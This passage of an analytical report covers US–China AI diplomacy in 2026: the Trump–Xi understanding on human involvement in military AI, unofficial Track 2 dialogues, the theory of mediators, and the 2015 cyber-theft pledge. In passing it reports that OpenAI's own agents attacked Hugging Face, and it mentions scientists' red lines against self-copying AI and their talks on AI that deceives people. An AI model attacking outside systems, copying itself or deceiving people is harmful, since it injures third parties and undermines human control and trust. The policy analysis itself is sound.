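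In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A shared way of testing models would make it easier to agree on what counts as dangerous, and therefore on when to use the channel.

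### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Bessent gave three different versions of the military understanding on CNBC. He first said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

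Only the first would cover a small strike, and Bessent did not define a major action. The third covers the launch of an operation, so a commander could approve an attack and leave everything after that to software. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" over nuclear use that Biden and Xi had affirmed a need for in Lima. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but has little control over the outcome.

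Bessent's television remarks are the best account anyone has published, though it may be unfair to read them as closely as a treaty. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi's opening remarks were about the relationship as a whole. He said that the two leaders had explored the right way for major countries to get along and that he remained committed to working with Trump, The Straits Times reported. Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting has no specific limits on military systems.

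Xi very likely said something about human control, because he had spoken about it publicly at the White House two months earlier and had endorsed it for nuclear weapons in Lima. It is much less certain that he accepted a rule about major military operations. If an American president later accused China of breaking such a rule, he or she could cite only a Treasury secretary's recollection.

At the same Asia-Pacific summit, Trump spoke against "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching. His position is compatible with the understanding with Xi, because two governments can limit their own armed forces without an international regulator. But it makes an international inspectorate to check the promise unlikely. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already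 written in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). He presumably meant to rule out bodies such as an inspectorate for military AI.

### The chip rule of the same week

The 16 November rule on renting chips abroad came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent defended it in the CNBC interview in which he described the military understanding, saying that Washington had "curtailed" remote access. He also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200s they could still buy under licence because they were trying to build their own chips, and he guessed that they were many years behind.

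If CSIS is right that Xi hoped to prevent new export controls, the talks had not achieved that by November. Washington had conceded nothing on chips in return for the AI dialogue, and it tightened the rules the week the two presidents were due to meet.

Beijing responded more mildly than it had in 2022, when it cut off several sets of talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. This time two ministries objected, and Xi went to the airport to meet Trump's plane. The leaders' close relationship may have protected the talks, but Beijing was also hosting the summit, which it did not want to spoil, and it wanted the trade truce to continue. The rule may also have hurt less than it seemed to if Chinese companies were already turning away from American chips. A dispute with no summit planned would better test whether a close relationship between leaders protects talks.

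### Backing each other at the United Nations and as hosts

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three presidents issued a short declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its first point commits their countries to reforming the United Nations so that it can "respond more effectively to global challenges". This is minimal reciprocal support for reforms. Each leader can tell his public that two other great powers back his plans for the UN without having had to say what those plans are.

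The American and Chinese plans for governing AI are opposed. At the 2024 Geneva talks, Beijing asked for the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, while Kratsios rejects global governance of AI altogether. A commitment vague enough to cover both positions gives neither leader much stake in the other's success. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

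The three presidents did not mention AI in the declaration, although the fourth point, on nuclear risks, was an obvious place for it. There they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao Qian's at Tsinghua, had proposed in May that China and the United States extend their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to the other nuclear powers, including Russia. One more sentence in the declaration would have begun that extension. Sullivan has written that Russian opposition to language on human control helped to delay the Lima statement, and the same opposition may have kept it out of the Shenzhen declaration. None of the three governments is known to have explained the omission.

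In September Trump and Xi made a more modest but better-defined promise to support each other as hosts of that autumn's two large summits, APEC in Shenzhen and the G20 in Miami. Each also said he intended to attend the other's summit. Trump went to Shenzhen, and Xi was due in Miami in mid-December. Because attendance is public and an absence would embarrass the host, such promises give some evidence of whether the two men keep their word, though attending a summit is a much smaller commitment than limiting military AI.

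### Two presidents, two finance officials and a truce

There is a good case for running AI talks this way. Biden's officials needed six months to arrange one meeting on AI and more than a year to negotiate the Lima sentence. Trump's government announced its idea for an alert system on a Sunday and had Beijing's written agreement by the following weekend. Bessent and He can raise AI at meetings they would be holding anyway, and each can go straight to his president. Because they also handle trade, they have something to offer each other when AI talks stall, which Sullivan and Wang largely lacked. Analysts quoted by CBS News saw no breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

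Progress was slower between summits. Bessent had expected AI talks within eight weeks of the Beijing visit, but they took place about eighteen weeks after it, on the eve of the presidents' next meeting. The technical questions about the channel were still open in November. Leaders and their deputies seem able to agree on a principle quickly when a summit is a few days away, but practical details, such as who answers a call at three in the morning, need specialists who have time to work them out.

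The choice of deputies creates a further gap, because neither Bessent nor He commands soldiers. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so a promise about military operations has to go through him. The foreign ministry's September list mentions a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries were to conclude "as soon as possible". If an AI system caused a clash at sea, officials would have to work out during the clash which arrangement applied.

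Trump's cabinet has also disagreed about chips. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If so, the policy would last only until Trump changed his instructions.

Trump's own view of the relationship is much the same. He told Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and the two men made a show of their friendship in Shenzhen, hugging at the aircraft stairs and later riding an escalator with Xi's hand on Trump's wrist. Xi told Trump that his efforts would go down in history. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that they had taken tea with their wives and toured the National Archives in Washington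 that September. This warmth probably makes it easier for one to believe the other in an emergency, but it could also become a liability in American politics. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, and Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the meeting with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment". A Democratic president might take the same view of anything Trump and Xi had agreed in private.

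The expiry of the trade truce may be a more immediate threat to the AI talks than the next presidential election. In September the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and left its future to the presidents' meeting in Miami, along with final approval of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, and it might if specialists ran it and the two governments kept it separate from other disputes. For now, Bessent and He are in charge of both the trade talks and the AI talks. If the truce lapsed in January, they would be fighting over tariffs at a time when they might also have to believe each other about an AI accident.

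## Scholars, executives and third countries as go-betweens on AI

Someone outside the tariff dispute might help the two governments believe each other, if both were willing to listen. There are many candidates. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve unofficial dialogues on the subject between China and the West. Whether any participant could vouch for one government to the other depends on what reason the other would have to believe them.

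### Why a neutral messenger is hard to believe

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's military government, that Britain would fight if he refused to negotiate. Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

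In *Which Side Are You On* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains the difference by what each messenger wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have given the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. Russia favoured Serbia and had no reason to frighten it into a needless concession. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the invasion threat mattered little.

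More surprisingly, he claims that a neutral messenger has the same problem as Haig. Suppose Washington wants to field an AI system that speeds up its air defences, and Beijing threatens to respond by rushing out an untested system of its own. Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing is bluffing. Holding back is worth 4 to Washington. Going ahead is worth 10 if Beijing is bluffing and 0 if it is not, which averages 5, so Washington goes ahead.

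Suppose a go-between can tell a bluff from a real threat four times out of five. If Washington believed a warning from this person, it would hold back, because going ahead would be worth only 2. If it believed an all-clear, going ahead would be worth 8. But a go-between who cares only about preventing the dangerous reply will always warn, because even when Beijing seems to be bluffing, there is one chance in five that it isn't, and a warning, if believed, removes that risk. Washington knows this, so it ignores the warning, goes ahead and gets the dangerous reply half the time.

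A go-between who shares Washington's scores, by contrast, does better by telling the truth in both cases. When Beijing seems to be bluffing, an honest report scores 8 and a false warning scores 4. When the threat seems real, an honest report scores 4 and a false all-clear scores 2. Washington can therefore believe what it hears, and the chance of the dangerous reply falls from one half to one in ten.

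The go-between needs to share Washington's interests only partly. Suppose it values each point of Washington's score at *w* and loses 6 points itself if the dangerous reply comes. When Beijing seems to be bluffing, telling the truth is worth 8*w* − 1.2 to the go-between and a false warning is worth 4*w*, so it does better by being honest if *w* is above 0.3. Kydd's model is more general, because one side chooses how large a concession to offer. He also finds a minimum amount of bias, as well as a maximum, since a messenger more stubborn than the government it favours would hide real threats.

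Kydd points out that such people are rare. They need to know the other side well without sharing its preferences, and long acquaintance tends to produce both the knowledge and the shared preferences. They also need their own sources of information. A government that bluffs its rival will bluff the messenger too, so an American scholar who learns about Beijing's intentions only from Chinese officials can relay only what those officials want relayed.

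The statistical evidence for the theory is suggestive. Kydd cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that countries that had started a crisis did worse when they were allied to the mediator, as the theory predicts. But many of those mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have bribed or threatened their allies.

Go-betweens can warn that a rival will fight, but after an AI accident they would more often have to vouch for someone, for example by assuring Washington that a break-in was not deliberate or that China was keeping its word about military AI. *When Can Mediators Build Trust* (Kydd 2006) finds that a friend of one side is no use for this, because a friend of Beijing might vouch for a promise that Beijing meant to break. Someone who wants only cooperation is no use either. A working paper, *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), states more plainly that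 the go-between must be someone who would rather see both sides stop cooperating than see one exploit the other.

Some of the people most worried about AI may not meet Kydd's condition. A researcher who thinks any slowdown makes the world safer would presumably welcome restraint by one country alone, and so might vouch for a country that would cheat. But the condition applies to a single round of dealing. A go-between who will meet the same officials again also has a reputation to protect, which is an argument for long-running dialogues.

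### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began meeting in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund their dialogue, and the teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Neither government pays for it. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

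Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, later led the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels from China's National Defense University among the Chinese participants, and mentions others who preferred not to be identified. Under Kydd's theory, such people may be useful. Even if Kahl cannot persuade Beijing of anything, he can tell his former colleagues what he thinks the Chinese really fear, and they know that he shares their interests. A retired Chinese colonel can do the same in Beijing. The dialogue may be most useful for informing trusted advisers on both sides.

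The participants described their methods at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among its most useful products. A country has a reason to cut corners if it believes that its rival does not understand the dangers and will rush ahead anyway. The memos weakened that reason by showing each side that the other understood the dangers.

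Later the teams discussed imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system made a dangerous mistake, without saying whose system it was. In some games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each feared most.

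Ryan Hass of Brookings said the Chinese participants in the discussions were more sceptical than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across most tasks) would come soon or at all. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributed this partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical uses. That scepticism may help explain why the Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024 treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical.

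The most tangible result is a glossary. By the time of its 2024 report, the Tsinghua team had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and they had worked out a joint interpretation of 25. The first version came out on 30 August 2024, and nine terms were added in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the nine terms concerned AI risks and came from a round in Munich where the teams had proposed 20.

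Each team writes its own definition of a term, and readers can compare the two. This work is slow and commits nobody to anything. But Trump and Xi's understanding of November 2026 depends on what counts as a "major" military action and what it means for a human to be "involved". Officials who wanted to settle those questions could start from the teams' work on "meaningful human control", a phrase that Dong said the teams had used to map their differences.

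The participants make modest claims for these talks. Xiao Qian said that geopolitical tension had limited their progress and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. R. David Edelman, who takes part on the American side, told Brookings that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He also valued the "total deniability" it gives governments, which can take up an idea or walk away from it. Deniability makes experts freer to think aloud, but it also means neither government has to keep any promise the experts work out.

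### Officers, scientists and an old statesman

A separate series of talks, which included a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, focused on weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until each put its definitions in writing. They then discussed a voluntary code of conduct and standards for testing.

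In one exercise, a weapon from one imaginary country killed a pilot from another, and the first country blamed the algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation, so they began work on standards for investigating such accidents, including how the other country could be confident that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. The US–China incident channel has the same gap, because the country receiving an alert needs evidence to believe it.

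These meetings were not always friendly. A Chinese participant once suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether the cost was one dead American. The American team also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on them. The team briefed Pentagon officials before the Thailand round and planned to see them again afterwards, so its findings could reach the government.

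The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five sessions in Britain, China and Italy since October 2023, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in China Focus' annual essay contest. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI development, including systems that copy themselves without permission or help develop weapons. The red lines do not bind any laboratory. In Shanghai the next year, participants discussed AI systems that deceive people. The essay says private foundations pay for most work of this kind and argues that the scientists have influence because they also advise their governments.

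Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm better known for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024 and reported that the White House and Chinese officials knew about them. The companies had direct knowledge of how the most advanced models behave, which scholars lack. They also had commercial secrets, and Guest and Williams note that a developer may not want its employees at such meetings in case they reveal what it has achieved internally.

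Henry Kissinger also travelled to Beijing in July 2023, aged 100, and met Xi and China's defence minister. Beijing was then refusing the Pentagon a similar meeting with the minister. The White House publicly regretted that a private citizen could meet him when the government could not, and said it looked forward to hearing what Kissinger had learned. Chinese leaders had trusted Kissinger for half a century, and Washington knew whose side he was on. He came close to Kydd's description of a useful messenger, and such a person is very hard to replace. Kissinger died that November, two weeks after the Woodside summit.

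### Did any of it reach a government text?

The best candidate for a result of these unofficial dialogues is the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima. Kahl said in January 2025 that participants in his dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate who founded Minderoo, went further and told the same audience that the progress came from the glossary.

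Forrest's version is hard to reconcile with the dates. The glossary came out eleven weeks before Lima, and Sullivan says the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Kahl's more careful claim could be true, but the Tsinghua team's April 2024 report on what the dialogue had achieved does not mention nuclear weapons. The participants may have kept such a sensitive subject out of print.

Both governments also had their own reasons. The Pentagon had already committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. China was showing signs of being receptive by November 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already favoured the policy. China stated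 that position for the first time in Lima, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. Years of conversation may have helped Chinese officials conclude that the wording was safe, but nobody has published a draft or memo that shows this.

The incident channel of September 2026 is weaker evidence of scholars' influence. Xiao had called in May for ways to communicate about AI incidents, as aisafetychina reported, and in 2024 her centre had described plans to work on crisis control and emergency response. But Xi and Wang had already shown interest in an emergency line for AI when they were at Woodside in 2023, so officials had little need for scholars to suggest one.

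The anonymous participant in the Thailand talks credited Track 2 with putting AI on the Woodside agenda because AI is complicated and officials have to feel comfortable with a subject before they recommend it to a president. That reasoning is sensible, but the participant had spent years on such talks and would like them to have mattered. Kissinger's role is just as uncertain. He and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison wrote in October 2023 that Biden and Xi should discuss AI, but Sullivan and Wang had taken up the idea in Malta a month before. Kissinger's July visit came before the Malta meeting and could have helped.

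No one can document an idea passing from an unofficial AI dialogue into a government text. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because a government that takes an idea from a deniable meeting has no reason to credit the meeting. Private citizens have had a clearer influence on past dealings between rivals. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Soviet and American scientists set up instruments to monitor nuclear tests.

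A simpler obstacle may lie in Washington, where, according to China Focus, the Americans who attend AI dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to different professional circles. The essay gives the example of the glossary, whose definitions have no route into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body. Chinese scholars are closer to the state, so officials there are more likely to read their work, but Western colleagues find it harder to tell whether a scholar is giving a personal view or an official one.

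### What the officials doubt

Kimmel found signs of the same divide when he asked two groups about twelve possible topics for a US–China AI dialogue. One group was the seven former American officials cited earlier on nuclear risk, and the other was six people who work on AI safety or take part in Track 2 talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

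Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could work. The officials gave cooperation better than even odds on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which companies and governments everywhere depend on. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent.

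When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the danger that AI models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- biosecurity controls on the models themselves
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. Non-state actors were also Bessent's stated reason for the talks in May 2026. Respondents may have rated that topic highly because the governments had already chosen it.

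The groups are too small to show much about either profession. In a group of six, one person who changes a score from 2 to 5 moves the average by half a point. Kimmel recruited both groups through his own contacts, with some referrals, so he may have found people who think alike. The officials were all American, and a Chinese negotiator might rank the topics quite differently.

The gap is still believable, because people who think talks with China are hopeless seldom spend years attending them, and former negotiators remember the calls that Beijing did not answer. Either group could be wrong. The officials' experience is mostly of other subjects, such as trade and cyber theft, and the Track 2 participants have never had to get an agreement signed. But the gap creates a problem for the dialogues like the one Kydd describes, because officials know that the participants want cooperation and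 so discount their optimism.

### Executives with something to sell

Company executives have more obvious biases. A chip maker gains when Washington lets it sell to China, while an American AI developer may gain when Washington stops Chinese rivals from buying those chips. Executives from both can tell officials useful things, but officials have to work out how much of what they hear is lobbying.

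One way is to watch for statements that go against the speaker's interest. Kydd contrasts his own theory with an older argument by Randall Calvert, another political scientist, that biased advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. Washington learns little when a chip seller says that export controls don't work, but officials would have good reason to listen if the same seller admitted that a Chinese customer had diverted its chips to the army.

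Company staff could be useful go-betweens after an accident. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The admission embarrassed the company, which makes it easier to believe. If the victim had been Chinese, an OpenAI engineer with the records might have convinced Beijing that the attack was an accident more readily than an American diplomat could. Chinese investigators would still have had to consider whether Washington had asked the company to take the blame.

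Executives also meet their counterparts in talks on trade and technology. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in late October 2025, the same week Trump and Xi confirmed their truce in Busan. People from industry joined former officials and academics, and semiconductors were on the agenda, according to the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Scholars usually avoid bargaining over chips when they discuss AI safety. A dialogue that includes industry can at least explore what a bargain might look like, although some participants would profit from one.

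The roles can also overlap. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies. Forrest's fortune comes from Fortescue, a mining company that sells most of its iron ore to China, so he has a business reason as well as a humanitarian one to want calm between Washington and Beijing. There is no sign that he has steered the dialogue he helps to fund, but a sceptical official could still see him as someone who would welcome almost any agreement.

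### Countries that do more than host

Switzerland has hosted such meetings more often than most countries. The 2023 company talks and the 2024 government talks took place in Geneva, and in the summer of 2026 Xiao and Edelman shared a stage there at a United Nations conference on AI and security. Meeting in a neutral city spares both governments the awkwardness of travelling to the other's capital. There is no public evidence that Swiss officials carried an offer between Washington and Beijing or proposed wording to them.

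In November 2023 Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park over the objections of some British politicians, and its officials negotiated a declaration on AI risks that both the United States and China signed. Two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to start talks on AI. The declaration was general, and more than two dozen governments signed it, so neither rival promised the other anything specific. Britain's position has since moved closer to Washington's. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which 61 countries and blocs signed, according to China Focus. Britain knows American thinking well, but as a close ally it would have trouble persuading Beijing that it was neutral, the same difficulty Haig faced as a mediator.

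Singapore's government hosted a conference of AI researchers in April 2025 that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in AI safety. Its 88 signatories came from 11 countries and included Chinese researchers. Singapore's role went beyond providing a venue, although the signatories were scientists and not governments.

Singapore may also suit the role of go-between better than Britain does. Kydd's rule is that a messenger cannot be on both sides, but he mentions a possible exception when a dispute covers several issues and the messenger agrees with one party on some and with the other on the rest. Singapore relies on the American military presence in Asia and has close defence ties with Washington. It also trades heavily with China, and its data centres are among those that stand to lose business from Washington's November rule on renting chips. Washington and Beijing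 could therefore each have some reason to believe it. Nothing public suggests that either has asked Singapore to vouch for the other on AI.

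## Obama and Xi, 2015: a pledge against commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own businesses. They arranged no inspections, but American security firms had been tracking Chinese hacking groups for years, and their records give some idea of whether China kept the promise. These firms did something like the vouching that no third country is known to have done on AI.

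Obama had first confronted Xi about the theft in June 2013, at a summit in Sunnylands, California. That February, the security firm Mandiant had traced years of break-ins at companies to a unit of China's army. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying came out around the time of the summit, and Beijing called the complaint hypocritical. Washington answered that all states spy for national security, but a government should not steal a foreign company's designs and give them to that company's competitors.

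### An indictment, a leak and an envoy

In May 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. It had never before charged another government's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. The officers were unlikely to stand trial. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets.

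Xi was due to make his first state visit to the United States that September. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) describes how the White House used the upcoming visit to press Beijing on cyber theft. In late August Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, went to Beijing and apparently warned that the theft would spoil the visit. On 30 August The Washington Post reported that officials were drawing up sanctions against Chinese state-owned companies and individuals. According to Glaser and Vitello, the leak was timed to force Beijing to act. Xi agreed to send a special envoy, Meng Jianzhu.

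Meng sat on the Politburo and ran the Communist Party commission that oversees the police and the courts. He spent 9 to 12 September in Washington with Rice, the secretary of homeland security, the director of the FBI and other officials. Fortune (2015) reported that one session lasted all night. Afterwards China Daily (2015) announced an "important consensus" on fighting cybercrime. The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) mentioned only a "frank and open exchange". An unnamed American official told The Washington Post that the two sides had enough of a framework for the visit to go ahead, which was clearly what the Chinese wanted.

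Washington gave up very little in return. It held back sanctions it could still impose later and promised to refrain from a kind of theft it said it did not commit. Beijing accepted a distinction it had resisted for two years, and some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for this. Meng was an unusually good choice of deputy because he had authority over much of China's security apparatus. But he did not command the army, whose officers Washington had indicted, so only Xi could make the promise for them.

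### The wording and the problem of intent

On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The text appears in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). The Chinese foreign ministry repeated its substance in December, which made it hard for either side to dispute later what they had agreed.

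The two governments could easily dispute whether one of them had broken the pledge. An accuser would have to show that hackers stole the files, that a government ordered or knowingly supported the theft, and that it did so to help a business. Traces left on the victim's network can establish the theft and sometimes point to the government, but they seldom show the purpose. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, a suspected Chinese group broke into an American technology company and gathered data about navigation software. An army could use such software to guide missiles, and a manufacturer could put it in cars. If the data was for the army, the theft was ordinary espionage, which the pledge allowed. To find out, an investigator would have to follow the files into China and see who used them.

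Kimmel considers the pledge unenforceable because neither government trusts the other to judge intent. He expects similar trouble in AI talks, where each side is already suspicious of the other's plans for its most advanced systems.

The presidents also set up a twice-yearly dialogue between ministers. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would lead the American side, and China would send officials from its police, justice and state security ministries and its internet regulator. They would review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. If problems arose with a request, officials could escalate it through a new hotline. The hotline had a narrower purpose than the 2026 incident channel, which is for warnings. Nobody was assigned to decide whether either government had broken the pledge.

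The first meeting, in Washington that December, produced guidelines for making requests, procedures for the hotline and a plan for joint exercises in the spring. The ministers also discussed the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which American officials had blamed on China. Chinese police had arrested a few people over the theft shortly before Xi's visit, and Xinhua now reported that it had been an ordinary crime. American officials did not say whether they believed this. The arrests were an odd concession, because the pledge did not cover the theft of government files.

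Beijing made similar promises to Britain, Australia and others, and in November 2015 G20 leaders declared that no country "should" engage in commercial cyber theft. Critics complained that "should" made the commitment voluntary. The wider promise still mattered a little, because a government that broke its word would now have to answer to several partners.

### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The firm counted break-ins from early 2013 to May 2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. It used records from its breach investigations, its monitoring of customers' networks, and its own security software. It counted only cases in which the hackers succeeded in entering a network from outside. There were 262 of these, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

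The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The figure dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. The firm concluded that the pledge was one of several changes and not a turning point.

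FireEye's monthly figures count the break-ins that were active in each month, so an intrusion that lasted half a year presumably appears six times. That would explain how there could be 70 in one month and only 262 in all. If hackers break into ten companies every month and stay for six months each, the count settles at 60. If the companies learn to remove them within a month, it falls to ten, even though the hackers get in just as often. Some of the fall in FireEye's figures may therefore reflect better defences.

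The figures for the last few months are also the least reliable, because victims often take months to notice a break-in. A report published in June 2016 would have missed many that had begun that spring, so the final figure of fewer than five was probably too low. Late detection cannot explain the decline as a whole, which started two years earlier.

FireEye could see only what happened to its customers and to the companies that called it in. In June 2015 it had 3,100 customers in 67 countries, according to Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Its coverage was broad but not a random sample, and the firm acknowledged that it saw some regions better than others. Russia is not among the countries where it counted break-ins, so a Chinese group that switched from American to Russian targets would have disappeared from its figures.

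FireEye found that 13 of the 72 groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three of them entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no data being stolen. It also doubted that Beijing directed all the groups to the same degree, since they probably included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers.

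### The charge that China went back to stealing

American officials disagreed from the start about whether China was complying. In November 2015 the head of US counterintelligence, Bill Evanina, said he had seen "no indication" that China's behaviour had changed, while anonymous officials told The Washington Post that the Chinese army had cut back its theft of commercial secrets.

Officials under Donald Trump also disagreed about China's compliance. The two governments reaffirmed the 2015 commitments in October 2017, but in March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still stealing trade secrets from American companies' networks. The State Department cited this finding when Inside Cybersecurity asked about the pledge, and said only that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence. In July the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage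 in Cyberspace* (2018) reported that Chinese activity continued, but "at lower volumes" than before the pledge.

Some of the press took that report as a warning that commercial theft was growing, but Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* called this reading misleading. The confusion arose partly because the center used the definition of economic espionage in an American law, which covers any theft of a trade secret, whoever benefits, whereas the pledge forbids only theft meant to help businesses. Most of the operations the center described targeted either defence contractors or technology firms that supply both governments and private customers. China could have carried out many of these operations without breaking the pledge.

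The clearest accusation came that November from Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Asked whether China was violating the agreement, he said, "We think they are," Reuters reported. He added that the question was "not black and white" and that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Bloomberg reported that he thought China's behaviour had got worse over the previous year. Joyce had access to secret intelligence and was there to criticise China, so his admission that attacks had fallen is good evidence that the decline FireEye reported was real.

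In December 2018 the UK government blamed China's Ministry of State Security for a campaign by the group APT10, which targeted commercial secrets in Europe, Asia and the United States. It said that "elements of the Chinese government" were breaking China's promise to Britain. This statement came closer to proving a breach than most of the American ones, because Britain identified both a commercial target and the part of the state responsible. China had agreed to send the same ministry, among others, to the cybercrime dialogue.

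### Why the break-ins fell

The decline in attacks began more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it, though it may have helped it continue. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua 2017), a master's thesis by a US naval officer, compared FireEye's figures with attacks logged by the website Hackmageddon and concluded that the pledge had sped up the decline. Both sets of figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so they cannot show how much of the decline came from China's hackers getting better at hiding.

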